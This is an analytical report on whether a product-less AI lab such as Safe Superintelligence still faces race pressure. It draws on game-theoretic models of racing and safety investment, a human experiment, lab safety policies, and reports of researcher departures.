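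A lab that goes faster reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge, because that knowledge takes time to build up. But it also spends fewer months at each level, and something could go wrong in any month with a powerful model. With the numbers Gan uses, the loss of knowledge matters more over most of the range, so slowing down makes catastrophe less likely.

A lab's payoff, with one letter changed to avoid a clash with Han and colleagues' notation, is

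e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (pΠ + A)

H is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger from all three labs over the whole period, and e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe means H is about 1.39. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have. T is the number of months the lab takes to reach the end, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month. Π is the prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and A is what the lab is worth whoever wins.

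The chance of winning depends on when each lab arrives:

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

The parameter κ sets how much an early arrival helps, from zero, where the prize goes to a lab at random, to very large values, where the race is winner-take-all. Gan uses 0.075, which is fairly mild. A lab that arrives a year before two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. The prize is worth three times A, so the winner ends up with four times as much as each of the others.

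Suppose the three labs are level and one of them considers taking a month longer. Gan works out in three steps when that lab would agree to the extra month.

The first is the benefit of waiting. Let v be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if all three labs waited a month. If only one waits, the hazard falls by about v/3, because the other two still contribute their shares.

The lab that waits loses 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff. Of this, 0.25 per cent comes from receiving the payoff later, and 2.5 per cent comes from a fall of about 1.67 percentage points in its chance of winning.

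Finally, the lab compares the two. It agrees to wait if v/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, so v has to be at least 8.25 per cent. For N labs, the condition is

v ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs could end up with, here a half. The right-hand side is the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear.

If the prize didn't depend on speed, κ would be zero and the hurdle would fall to 0.75 per cent. This is still three times the discount rate because of the *hazard externality*, the danger from a lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. When one lab waits, its two rivals also become safer, but it gains nothing from that. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, no lab falls behind and everyone's safety is taken into account, so the hurdle is just the discount rate, 0.25 per cent.

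| | Hurdle for a month of delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.33 per cent is still a lot of computing by month 55, because Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months and so has grown more than 500-fold by then. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe much less, to only 47 per cent.

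### Giving up income, or giving up the prize

Gan's formula treats the two meanings of "no products" very differently.

The formula has no term for sales during the race, so a lab that gives up that income still faces a hurdle of 8.3 per cent and is in as much of a hurry as before. Treating this as a finding about SSI would be close to circular, since Gan left sales out on purpose. But it does show that a fairly mild advantage from arriving first could be enough, without sales, to make labs race at a speed that Gan associates with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

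Gan does not report the case of a lab that doesn't care about the prize at all, but it can be calculated from the formula. The terms with κ drop out for that lab, its hurdle falls to 0.75 per cent, and it chooses a research share of 0.33 per cent and takes 55 months. Its rivals still want the prize. With one fewer competitor, their hurdle falls only to about 7.6 per cent, and they slow down much less than the indifferent lab does.

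Even the indifferent lab's hurdle depends on how patient it is. Gan's discount rate is 3 per cent a year, which seems low for a start-up funded by venture capital. If a lab's investors discounted at, say, 20 per cent, its hurdle would be about 4.6 per cent without any prize for speed. Impatient investors could restore more than half of the pressure that indifference to the prize had removed.

SSI's founders don't claim to be indifferent. They may be closer to a lab that still wants the prize but counts all the danger its own research creates, including the danger to others. If all three labs are like this, Gan calculates a hurdle of 2.75 per cent, a research share of 3.1 per cent and a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is far better than 75 per cent but still alarming. This case would fit SSI only if its founders worried as much about their own lab's system as about anyone else's,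 and people who start a lab for the sake of safety usually don't.

A new lab can also raise the pressure on the others, whether or not it sells anything. Holding the prize and the strength of the contest fixed, Gan finds a hurdle of 5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. In the calibrated example, two labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four labs put in 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent chance. For these figures, Gan assumes that a new lab doesn't add to the industry's danger at a given research share. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, having more labs can make each one slow down, although the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

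### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan assumes, rather than predicts, that labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. At that speed, a month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, yet the labs don't delay. Discounting and the hazard externality can explain why they would turn down a cut of less than 0.75 points. The contest for the prize has to account for the other 7.5 points.

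The strength of the contest is therefore a remainder, so it would include anything else that makes labs hurry. This is a serious weakness here, because pressure from customers could be part of it. Suppose half of the 7.5 points came from interim income. If every lab gave up its customers, the hurdle would drop to 4.5 per cent. In Gan's results for a contest half as strong, which has the same hurdle, the research share falls to 8 per cent, the takeoff period lasts 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent instead of 75. The even split is made up, but nothing in the model rules it out. The model therefore shows that race pressure can be severe without customers, but not that customers add little to it.

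Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total reduction to 6 per cent under a common rule. If labs are first made to count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of the danger it creates responds more strongly to any reason to hurry, so removing either force weakens the other. Averaging the two orders gives the contest a 65 per cent share of the reduction, but that is only a convention for dividing a joint effect.

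Gan describes the prize in the model as commercial leadership, and suggests that arriving first may not settle who leads because customers can switch to a later model. So the labs are still competing for customers, but for those they would have after the race. This fits SSI quite well, since its investors expect superintelligence to pay off eventually. It fits less well with a founder who wants to be first for the sake of safety. Such a founder might treat a rival's victory as worthless or worse, and have a higher hurdle than Gan's labs, which keep A when they lose.

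Two of the inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. How much danger a month of safety research removes is also a judgement, which Gan fits to the same group's guess that a regime of outside risk assessment would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 40 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which uses the same basic model for a single lab, acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

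If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing hurdle is only 1.7 per cent. Removing the contest first then closes 69 per cent of the gap, and removing it second closes 20 per cent, so on average the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, a month of delay is worth so little that discounting and the hazard externality push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for such outcomes, though the survey questions weren't about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. Someone who accepts figures that low should expect labs in this model to hurry whether or not there is a prize for speed.

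The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes labs choose a research share of 50 per cent. If Gan instead keeps κ at 0.075, the labs go as fast as they can, with a research share of 95 per cent. The contest remains important in most of the other variations Gan tries, but these all share the same basic structure, so they are weaker support than the same number of independent models would be.

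### Giving the customers' computing power to safety

The analysis so far has held the labs' safety share at 5 per cent, which leaves out one way that dropping products might help. Gan points out that computing power used to serve customers is worth nothing to the labs in this model, so a lab that was free to choose would move it into safety. In reality, a lab without products could likewise use for safety the computing power that another company uses to answer customers' questions.

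Gan tests part of this idea by imposing larger safety shares on every lab. With a 10 per cent safety share, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 per cent, and with 25 per cent it falls to 53.6 per cent. The labs also speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 58.9 per cent in the first case and to 75 per cent in the second. With more safety knowledge, a month of delay removes less danger, so the labs gain less by waiting.

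When labs put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety and 75 per cent into capability research, nothing is left for customers. This is in effect an industry made up entirely of labs without products, and its chance of catastrophe is still above 50 per cent. If the labs had kept capability research at 50 per cent, the chance would be about 46 per cent by Gan's formulas, so speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

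Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they go. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk but wouldn't slow the race. SSI didn't sign it, and if the model is right, signing would have done little to change its reasons for hurrying.

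A lab that moved its customers' computing power into safety *without* speeding up would do better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies this case, with a regulator dividing a single lab's computing power. If customers give up about a tenth of the value they get from the lab's services during the takeoff period, safety's share of computing power can rise to 14.8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent with no delay in capabilities. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the chance to about 51 per cent, since knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. In the most extreme case Gan tabulates, customers keep 4.3 per cent of the computing power, safety gets nearly 46 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 31 per cent, or slightly less with better timing.

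This is the most favourable result for labs without products in any of these models, but it depends on how they use the freedom. The lab in the companion paper has no goals of its own and does what the regulator decides. Rivals appear only as a 12-month limit on how late any new capability may arrive. A real lab that stopped serving customers could use the same computing power to get ahead. SSI's founding promise is compatible with either choice.

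A company that already sells its models may also free less computing power by ending sales than one would expect. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which put paying customers' share of its spending on computing power at no more than 38 per cent in 2025 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If Anthropic stopped selling, it would free at most about a quarter of its computing power. Most of the computing power a regulator could redirect to safety is already in other uses. Using the 2026 figures, Gan finds that customers would lose less, for the same gain in safety, if the computing power came from capability research rather than from serving them.

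The companion paper doesn't measure what a lab would lose by giving up sales. It has no prices, and values customer services with an index of how much computing power customers get and how good the models are. It also takes the growth of the lab's computing power as given, which is reasonable over a year or two because labs order most of their computing power well in advance. But a company that stopped selling would lose the income that was going to pay for its next chips, and would have to raise that money from investors or fall behind.

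## How rivals' progress changes the choice between speed and safety

The calculations so far mostly assume that labs are equally advanced or know how far apart they are. Real labs, including those that sell no products, learn about each other gradually from releases, job moves, chip purchases and rumours, and they revise their plans as they learn more.

### From a rival's advance to a shorter test

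Suppose a lab hears in March that a rival has solved a problem the lab had expected to take the rival until Christmas. The lab guesses how much sooner the rival will now finish, then re-estimates its own chance of finishing first and how much each planned month of testing would reduce that chance. None of these steps involves a customer. But when the lab's chance falls, a month of testing doesn't always reduce it by more than before.

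The table uses Gan's formula for the chance of winning to show what share of its expected payoff a lab loses by taking one month longer. It assumes three labs, with the prize and the fairly mild contest of Gan's baseline. The loss depends on A, which is what the lab is worth whoever wins, so the table compares a lab that has Gan's A, a third of the prize, with a lab whose A is zero. It leaves out the small loss from receiving the payoff later.

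| Lab's position | Chance of winning | Loss from a month's delay, with a fallback | Loss with no fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ahead of both rivals | 55% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Level with both | 33% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| A year behind both | 17% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

A lab with a fallback feels the most pressure when it is level with its rivals. If it learns that both rivals are a year ahead, a month's delay takes a slightly smaller share of what it can still expect to gain, because two-thirds of that is the fallback, which delay doesn't reduce. For a lab with no fallback, the same news means that a month's delay takes a larger share, because everything it can expect comes from winning, and delay reduces a small chance of winning by a larger proportion than a big one.

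Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has less to fall back on than a company with paying customers, so giving up products may have made it more sensitive to bad news about its position in the race. But a founder who would be glad to see any lab succeed safely has a lot to fall back on, even if the company ends up worthless. Meta's offer to buy SSI also suggests that its staff and ideas would be worth something to another company.

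A lab that has fallen behind may also care less about safety because its own system will probably never be used. This happens in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which adds luck to the Armstrong model. Its two players are states building a dangerous military technology, and neither earns anything before the race ends. The player with the higher score usually wins, and a parameter m, called *decisiveness*, sets how much a lead counts. If m is 10, a player whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73 per cent of the time. As m grows, the model approaches Armstrong's, where the player with the higher score always wins.

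If both players know each other's capability, the payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of

s = (1 − e)s′ + 1/(mP′)

up to a maximum of 1. Here s′ is the rival's safety level, P′ is the rival's chance of winning, and e is enmity. When the rival's chance of winning goes up, the last term shrinks and the player takes fewer precautions.

In a model with m at 10 and enmity at 1, two equally capable players each choose a safety level of 0.2. If one is more capable by 0.2, it chooses 0.29 and the other chooses 0.15. With a gap of 0.5, they choose 0.49 and 0.13. The less capable player becomes more reckless as the gap grows, but the overall risk of disaster falls from 80 per cent to 76 and then 58, because the more careful player is also more likely to win.

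The two models disagree about laggards because they make different assumptions about which labs can cause a disaster. In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner's technology can cause one, so a likely loser has little reason to be careful. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab also destroys the laggard's fallback. Gan's assumption seems to fit accidents during development better, while Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumption seems to better fit decisions about how long to test a finished system.

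*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rivalry between states, further narrows the conditions under which a laggard takes risks. A laggard uses a risky technology while it is behind only if it is strongly hostile to the leader and the gap between them is small. If it is only moderately hostile, or isn't very capable, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

### An experiment with human players

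*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of online volunteers played a version of the race game from Han's earlier work, with each player running a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, the players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

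Only players who won or tied then faced a possible setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the fraction of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. In the main sample of 338, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play.

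The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The lower risk may have affected their choices, but the group also had a different make-up. About two-thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60 per cent group. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

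The game's payoffs may explain why the higher risks deterred people so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win, and even in the 90 per cent group it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. A player who makes that one move can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 from playing Safe throughout and tying. Players therefore have good reason to take slightly more risk than their rival, even when constant Unsafe play carries a large penalty.

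Fernández Domingos and Han obtained their results on rivalry from exploratory analyses, which they ran after their main predictions failed. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In their fullest regression, the odds that a player who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The relationship was weaker in the type of analysis they had preregistered, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

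The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect is statistically significant only in a regression that also controls for the player's first move, and only barely (p = 0.048). But among players who had just played Unsafe against an opponent who played Safe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to play Unsafe again. That could be because people who often play Unsafe both get ahead and keep playing Unsafe.

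Unsafe play also earned more in every round, so the experiment doesn't isolate a race without interim income. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. Playing Unsafe therefore added 1.4 units per round whatever the opponent did, or 12.6 units over nine rounds. This steady reward probably raised the general level of unsafe play, but it can't easily explain why players changed their choices after an opponent's unsafe move, since it didn't depend on what the opponent did.

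An experiment on this report's question would set that reward to zero and give some players no rival. Every player here had a rival, so the results can't show how much unsafe play the rivalry caused. Players may also have copied unsafe moves out of annoyance or a sense of fairness, rather than because they calculated it would help them win. People playing for £2 risked only their own earnings, while a disaster at a lab could kill bystanders. I would treat the copying as a plausible sign of how people respond to a reckless competitor, and the effect of falling behind as a hypothesis to test.

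### When rivals can't see

The volunteers saw their opponent's moves, earnings, risk and position after every round, but SSI's rivals see almost nothing of what SSI is doing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about AI races, warns that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on.

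Learning about rivals' progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the Armstrong model, knowing more about capabilities often increases the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on balance, a race is safer when capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, except when a small lead nearly settles the outcome. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically.

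Their set-up also suggests how a competitor might respond to a lab like SSI. With m still at 10 and enmity at 1, if SSI has chosen a safety level of 0.2, a competitor that knows it is level with SSI also chooses 0.2. A competitor that thinks SSI is equally likely to be far ahead or far behind, by 0.5 either way, chooses about 0.55, because a little extra speed would hardly ever change who wins. Real uncertainty about SSI's progress could therefore make its rivals more cautious, at least until they heard a rumour that SSI had drawn level. SSI's secrecy would make such a rumour hard to refute.

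Rivals can also overestimate a lab's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders didn't know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail. When an AI lab tells outsiders nothing, its competitors have to judge it by its reputation and funding, and SSI has a famous founder and billions of dollars. Competitors would find these much less alarming if SSI had also released a mediocre product.

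Secrecy does more damage when labs are trying to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race, or they can "pace", which means keeping their capabilities level with safety knowledge.

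Whether two equally advanced firms keep to a safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they won't. If it is high, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and always racing isn't. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When firms do keep to the safe pace, they do so without a law or contract to enforce it, because each expects the other to start racing if it cheats.

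That threat works only if firms can detect cheating. In one version of the model, a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see them until then. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the lag is six months, a firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can notice. It keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on. In the middle range of danger, pacing can therefore survive only if the lag is short enough. With the profit figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant hazard once capabilities are ahead of safety, raising the hazard from 0.75 to 0.9 increases the longest workable lag from 0.27 to 0.61 in the model's units of time. Any lag is workable at a hazard of 1 or more, and none is below 0.5.

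SSI has gone more than two years without deploying anything, so if it has made progress, its lag is very long by the industry's standards. But the model's result doesn't apply directly to SSI. The firms in the model earn profits throughout, and they have a reason to cheat because a lead raises those profits. The model also treats hidden systems as harmless until deployment and gives both firms the same lag. It probably describes SSI's competitors better than SSI, since they have profits to protect and can't tell whether SSI would take advantage of their restraint.

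*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the news is slow enough, a firm may never gain by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news removes that equilibrium, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm believes strongly enough that the other may be the kind that never stops, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.

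In this model, a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet. The problem is extreme when the rival sells no products. Some labs announced pauses in 2026, but if OpenAI stopped releasing models without an announcement, customers would still notice within months. If SSI had stopped work on more capable systems last spring, outsiders would have seen no difference. SSI might be the most cautious lab in the industry and still not make any other lab more cautious, because nobody can respond to restraint they don't know about.

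SSI could show rivals how far it has progressed without selling anything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside body that follows a company's internal work and reports on it before deployment. They give the example of METR, which assesses AI models and their risks. A lab could let such an evaluator confirm roughly how capable its best system is while keeping its methods secret. Rivals' uncertainty about the lab's progress would no longer ease the pressure to race, but they could check whether the lab was keeping to a slower pace.

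### A lab on a different technical path

If SSI's technical approach is as unusual as Sutskever says, the company may have less reason to react when another lab releases a slightly better model. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is high when the new technology is the next version of an existing one, and low when success requires searching through many ideas to find one that works, which sounds more like SSI's work.

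In the level race with enmity 1, each side's safety level is 2/m. It is 0.2 when m is 10 and 0.5 when m is 4, and it reaches full safety when m is 2 or less. Bad news also has a proportionally smaller effect when m is lower. A player that learns it is 0.2 less capable than its rival cuts its safety level by about 24 per cent when m is 10, but by only 12 per cent when m is 4. This is because luck plays a larger part when m is lower, so giving up safety gains less of an advantage.

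But the model uses the same m for both players, which may not fit SSI's race. The large labs could be in a fairly predictable contest with each other while SSI looks for something new. SSI would then feel little pressure from a rival's small improvements, but it would still lose the prize if a rival reached superintelligence first with the ordinary approach. From a big advance on that path, SSI would learn that it has less time, but nothing about how to finish its own work.

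Labs using the same approach can copy each other's successes, so a leader's advance doesn't put the others as far behind as it first seems. A lab with an unusual method has less to copy. I suspect SSI reacts less than other labs to most news, but more to the rare news that the standard approach is about to succeed. There is no public record of how it has reacted to either kind of news.

### What two written policies say about rivals

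Executives at the large labs say that rivals affect how fast their labs move. *Racing to Ruin* quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Neither quoted remark mentions customers.

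The same concern appears in safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic pledged in an earlier version to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't in place, but dropped that pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

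Anthropic's condition for pausing is close to the logic of the Armstrong model, where the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The condition depends on the company's position relative to its rivals, not on its sales, so a lab with no customers could adopt it unchanged. If that lab were level with its competitors, it would not have to pause, just as Anthropic would not in the same position.

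The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards OpenAI requires for dangerous capabilities, allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

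The clause can be defended without reference to racing, because withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm once it is available elsewhere. But the clause could still affect the race as in the experiment, where one player's unsafe move made the other's more likely. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far it can follow, but if several labs had clauses like this, each could end up only slightly safer than the most careless lab.

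Both documents support the view that rivals' progress and conduct put pressure on safety even when sales are not at stake. But they are weak evidence for it, because companies with billions of dollars in revenue wrote them. A significant lead in capability is also a commercial advantage, and a rival that skips safeguards may win customers by releasing sooner. A company worried about losing business would probably rather write about a reckless competitor than about its own revenue. The companies may also have had both worries and seen no need to separate them.

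A similar clause from a lab that sold nothing would be much better evidence. SSI's founding statement doesn't contain one, and its promise to keep safety ahead makes no exception for what competitors do. This counts a little in favour of the founders' claim, but such a promise is easier to make in a short founding statement than to keep after a rival has pulled ahead.

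## Competition for researchers and computing power

A lab's position in the race can affect its access to researchers and chips even if it has no customers. When a rival pulls ahead, some of the lab's researchers may leave for the rival, and chip suppliers and investors may prefer to back the leader. The lab then has fewer people and chips to catch up with. Good researchers want to join a lab that seems to be doing well, and suppliers want to work with it, which helps it make further progress.

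This loop increases how far a delay sets a lab back. Suppose a lab spends three extra months testing a system. In a simple race model, that puts it three months behind where it would have been. But if the delay makes the lab look slow, enough people might leave to slow its work by 5 per cent for the next two years. The lab would then lose another 1.2 months, for a total of 4.2.

The loop depends on what people believe about a lab, which may differ from how well it is doing. A company with products can point to its sales and to what people do with its models, but a lab like SSI has to rely on its founder's reputation or show its work in private. It also has no revenue to match a rival's salary offers, so its recruits have to believe their shares will be worth a lot one day. Giving up products may therefore make a lab more dependent on looking like a future winner.

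### How the loop could squeeze safety

Safety tests and capability research often need the same chips, and some tests need about the same amount of computing power however large the lab is. A test that occupies 1,000 chips for a month takes 1 per cent of that month's computing power at a lab with 100,000 chips, and 10 per cent at a lab with 10,000. A smaller lab therefore gives up a larger share of its research to run the same tests. Managers also have a reason to give capability researchers chips first if those are the people rivals most want to hire. Sutskever's safety team at OpenAI reportedly lost resources when the company turned to products. A similar team could lose them at a lab that sold nothing but feared losing its most sought-after researchers.

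SSI has just over 50 employees and few places to fill, so hiring a specialist in testing can mean not hiring someone to work on capabilities. Many people at a company that small may work on both safety and capabilities. Even so, a researcher famous for making models more capable helps to attract investors and other researchers, which a careful tester may not.

A lab that needs staff or chips also has a reason to show its results early, perhaps before it has finished checking them. Showing them can speed up rivals. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever predicted that when one company releases an AI that learns as people do, the others won't know how it works, but they will know that "something different is possible" and start looking for it.

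Publishing progress figures can serve both safety and recruitment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains that the company has published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are competitively sensitive. OpenAI wants labs to agree on a common measure of progress so they can set shared safety standards. But researchers can also use such figures to see which lab is moving fastest.

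OpenAI adds that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It doesn't explain how much of this was lost business rather than lost progress or a weaker position with researchers. A lab without products would avoid only the lost business.

### Why researchers move

Daniel Gross, SSI's chief executive, left in mid-2025 for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever told Patel that he turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI, but Gross "in some sense said yes". He also said the move brought Gross a lot of "near-term liquidity", meaning wealth he could use soon, unlike shares in a company that might not pay off for many years.

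Patel had just told Sutskever that people were asking whether Gross would have left if SSI were making many breakthroughs. Outsiders were treating one departure as evidence about the company's research, which gave Sutskever a reason to stress the money. His explanation is plausible, but it is one founder's account of another's motives.

According to Sutskever, Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta. That counts against a strong version of the loop. SSI had only about 20 employees around that time, and Meta, which was rich enough to bid for all of SSI, could presumably have made each of them a very generous offer. Perhaps those who stayed believed in the research, or expected their shares to be worth more than anything Meta would pay.

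Thinking Machines Lab has lost most of its co-founders. Keegan reports in *Two cofounders leave Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI* that Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Lilian Weng followed in July. By then, only two of the six original co-founders remained, and 13 of the 42 founding members had left, according to Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026).

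Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reports that Metz moved again in August, to Meta's Superintelligence Labs, so he had worked for three rival labs within eight months. Researchers who move like this take with them some idea of what their former employers have tried, so even a very secretive lab can't count on keeping its work from rivals if its researchers leave.

Such moves can also delay a lab's work. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* cites industry analysts who think departures and quick returns can shift project timelines. Thinking Machines had to replace Zoph, its chief technology officer. The company now sells a product, so its losses are not evidence that lacking one hurts a lab. SSI, which sold nothing, appears to have kept its people better, but two companies are too few to show whether products made a difference.

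The reasons for the moves are often unclear, and accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* cites unnamed sources who claim that Thinking Machines dismissed him over his conduct. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced his return, said OpenAI didn't share Thinking Machines' concerns and had been arranging the hire for several weeks.

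Weng explained her departure in a farewell letter. According to Huxiu, she wrote that her body could no longer take the constant pressure and workload, and that she could not keep up the pace a start-up demands. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that she would lead a team there whose work includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Huxiu believes she wanted to escape the unlimited responsibilities of a co-founder, not AI research.

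Her experience suggests that a young research lab can be a more stressful place to work than a large company. She had been OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, and she found the start-up's pace harder to bear. Building a product may explain some of that pace, but a small lab trying to catch up with much larger ones would have many reasons to hurry even without one.

Nobody in these accounts says they moved to get access to more chips or because they believed the new employer would win. They may still have had these motives, since people may be reluctant to say such things about colleagues they are leaving. Most of them are also founders, whose reasons may differ from those of ordinary engineers.

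Concern about safety can also draw researchers away from leading labs, as it apparently did when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and, at least in part, when Sutskever left OpenAI. Singh describes a growing number of researchers leaving large technology companies to start their own labs. The Economist counted 29 neolabs, few of which could have hired anyone if researchers always followed the leader. A lab with a credible reputation for care might gain staff by slowing down, which would make the loop favour safety.

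### How much computing power SSI has for research

Patel asked Sutskever how SSI could tell which of its ideas was the next big advance when other labs had much more computing power. Sutskever replied that SSI had more computing power for research than its funding suggested. Larger companies raise far more money, he said, but they set aside much of it for *inference*, the computing that answers users' requests. They also need engineers and salespeople, and they put some of their research effort into product features. He argued that the difference "becomes a lot smaller" once one subtracts all this.

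Suppose a rival has ten times SSI's computing power but uses half of it to serve customers and a fifth of the rest for product features. It then has four times as much as SSI for other research, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the tenfold difference in total computing power.

The size of this correction depends on how much computing power customers use. If paying customers take the shares implied by Anthropic's accounts, a tenfold advantage would shrink to about sixfold on the 2025 figures and about sevenfold on those for the first half of 2026. Free users and work on product features would reduce it further, by an unknown amount. Sutskever is therefore right that the advantage is smaller than it looks, but for Anthropic at least, the correction seems fairly modest.

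Patel objected more directly, citing public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, not counting inference. SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever didn't dispute the figures, but answered that companies like OpenAI divide their research among many projects and types of data, so their computing power "becomes fragmented".

If SSI had spent all of its $3 billion on experiments over three years, that would have been $1 billion a year. SSI could have matched the spending on a single OpenAI programme only if OpenAI had split its budget evenly among five or six. Such a split is conceivable for a company that works on text, images, video and more. But SSI also has salaries to pay, and OpenAI could move its chips to a single promising idea if it found one.

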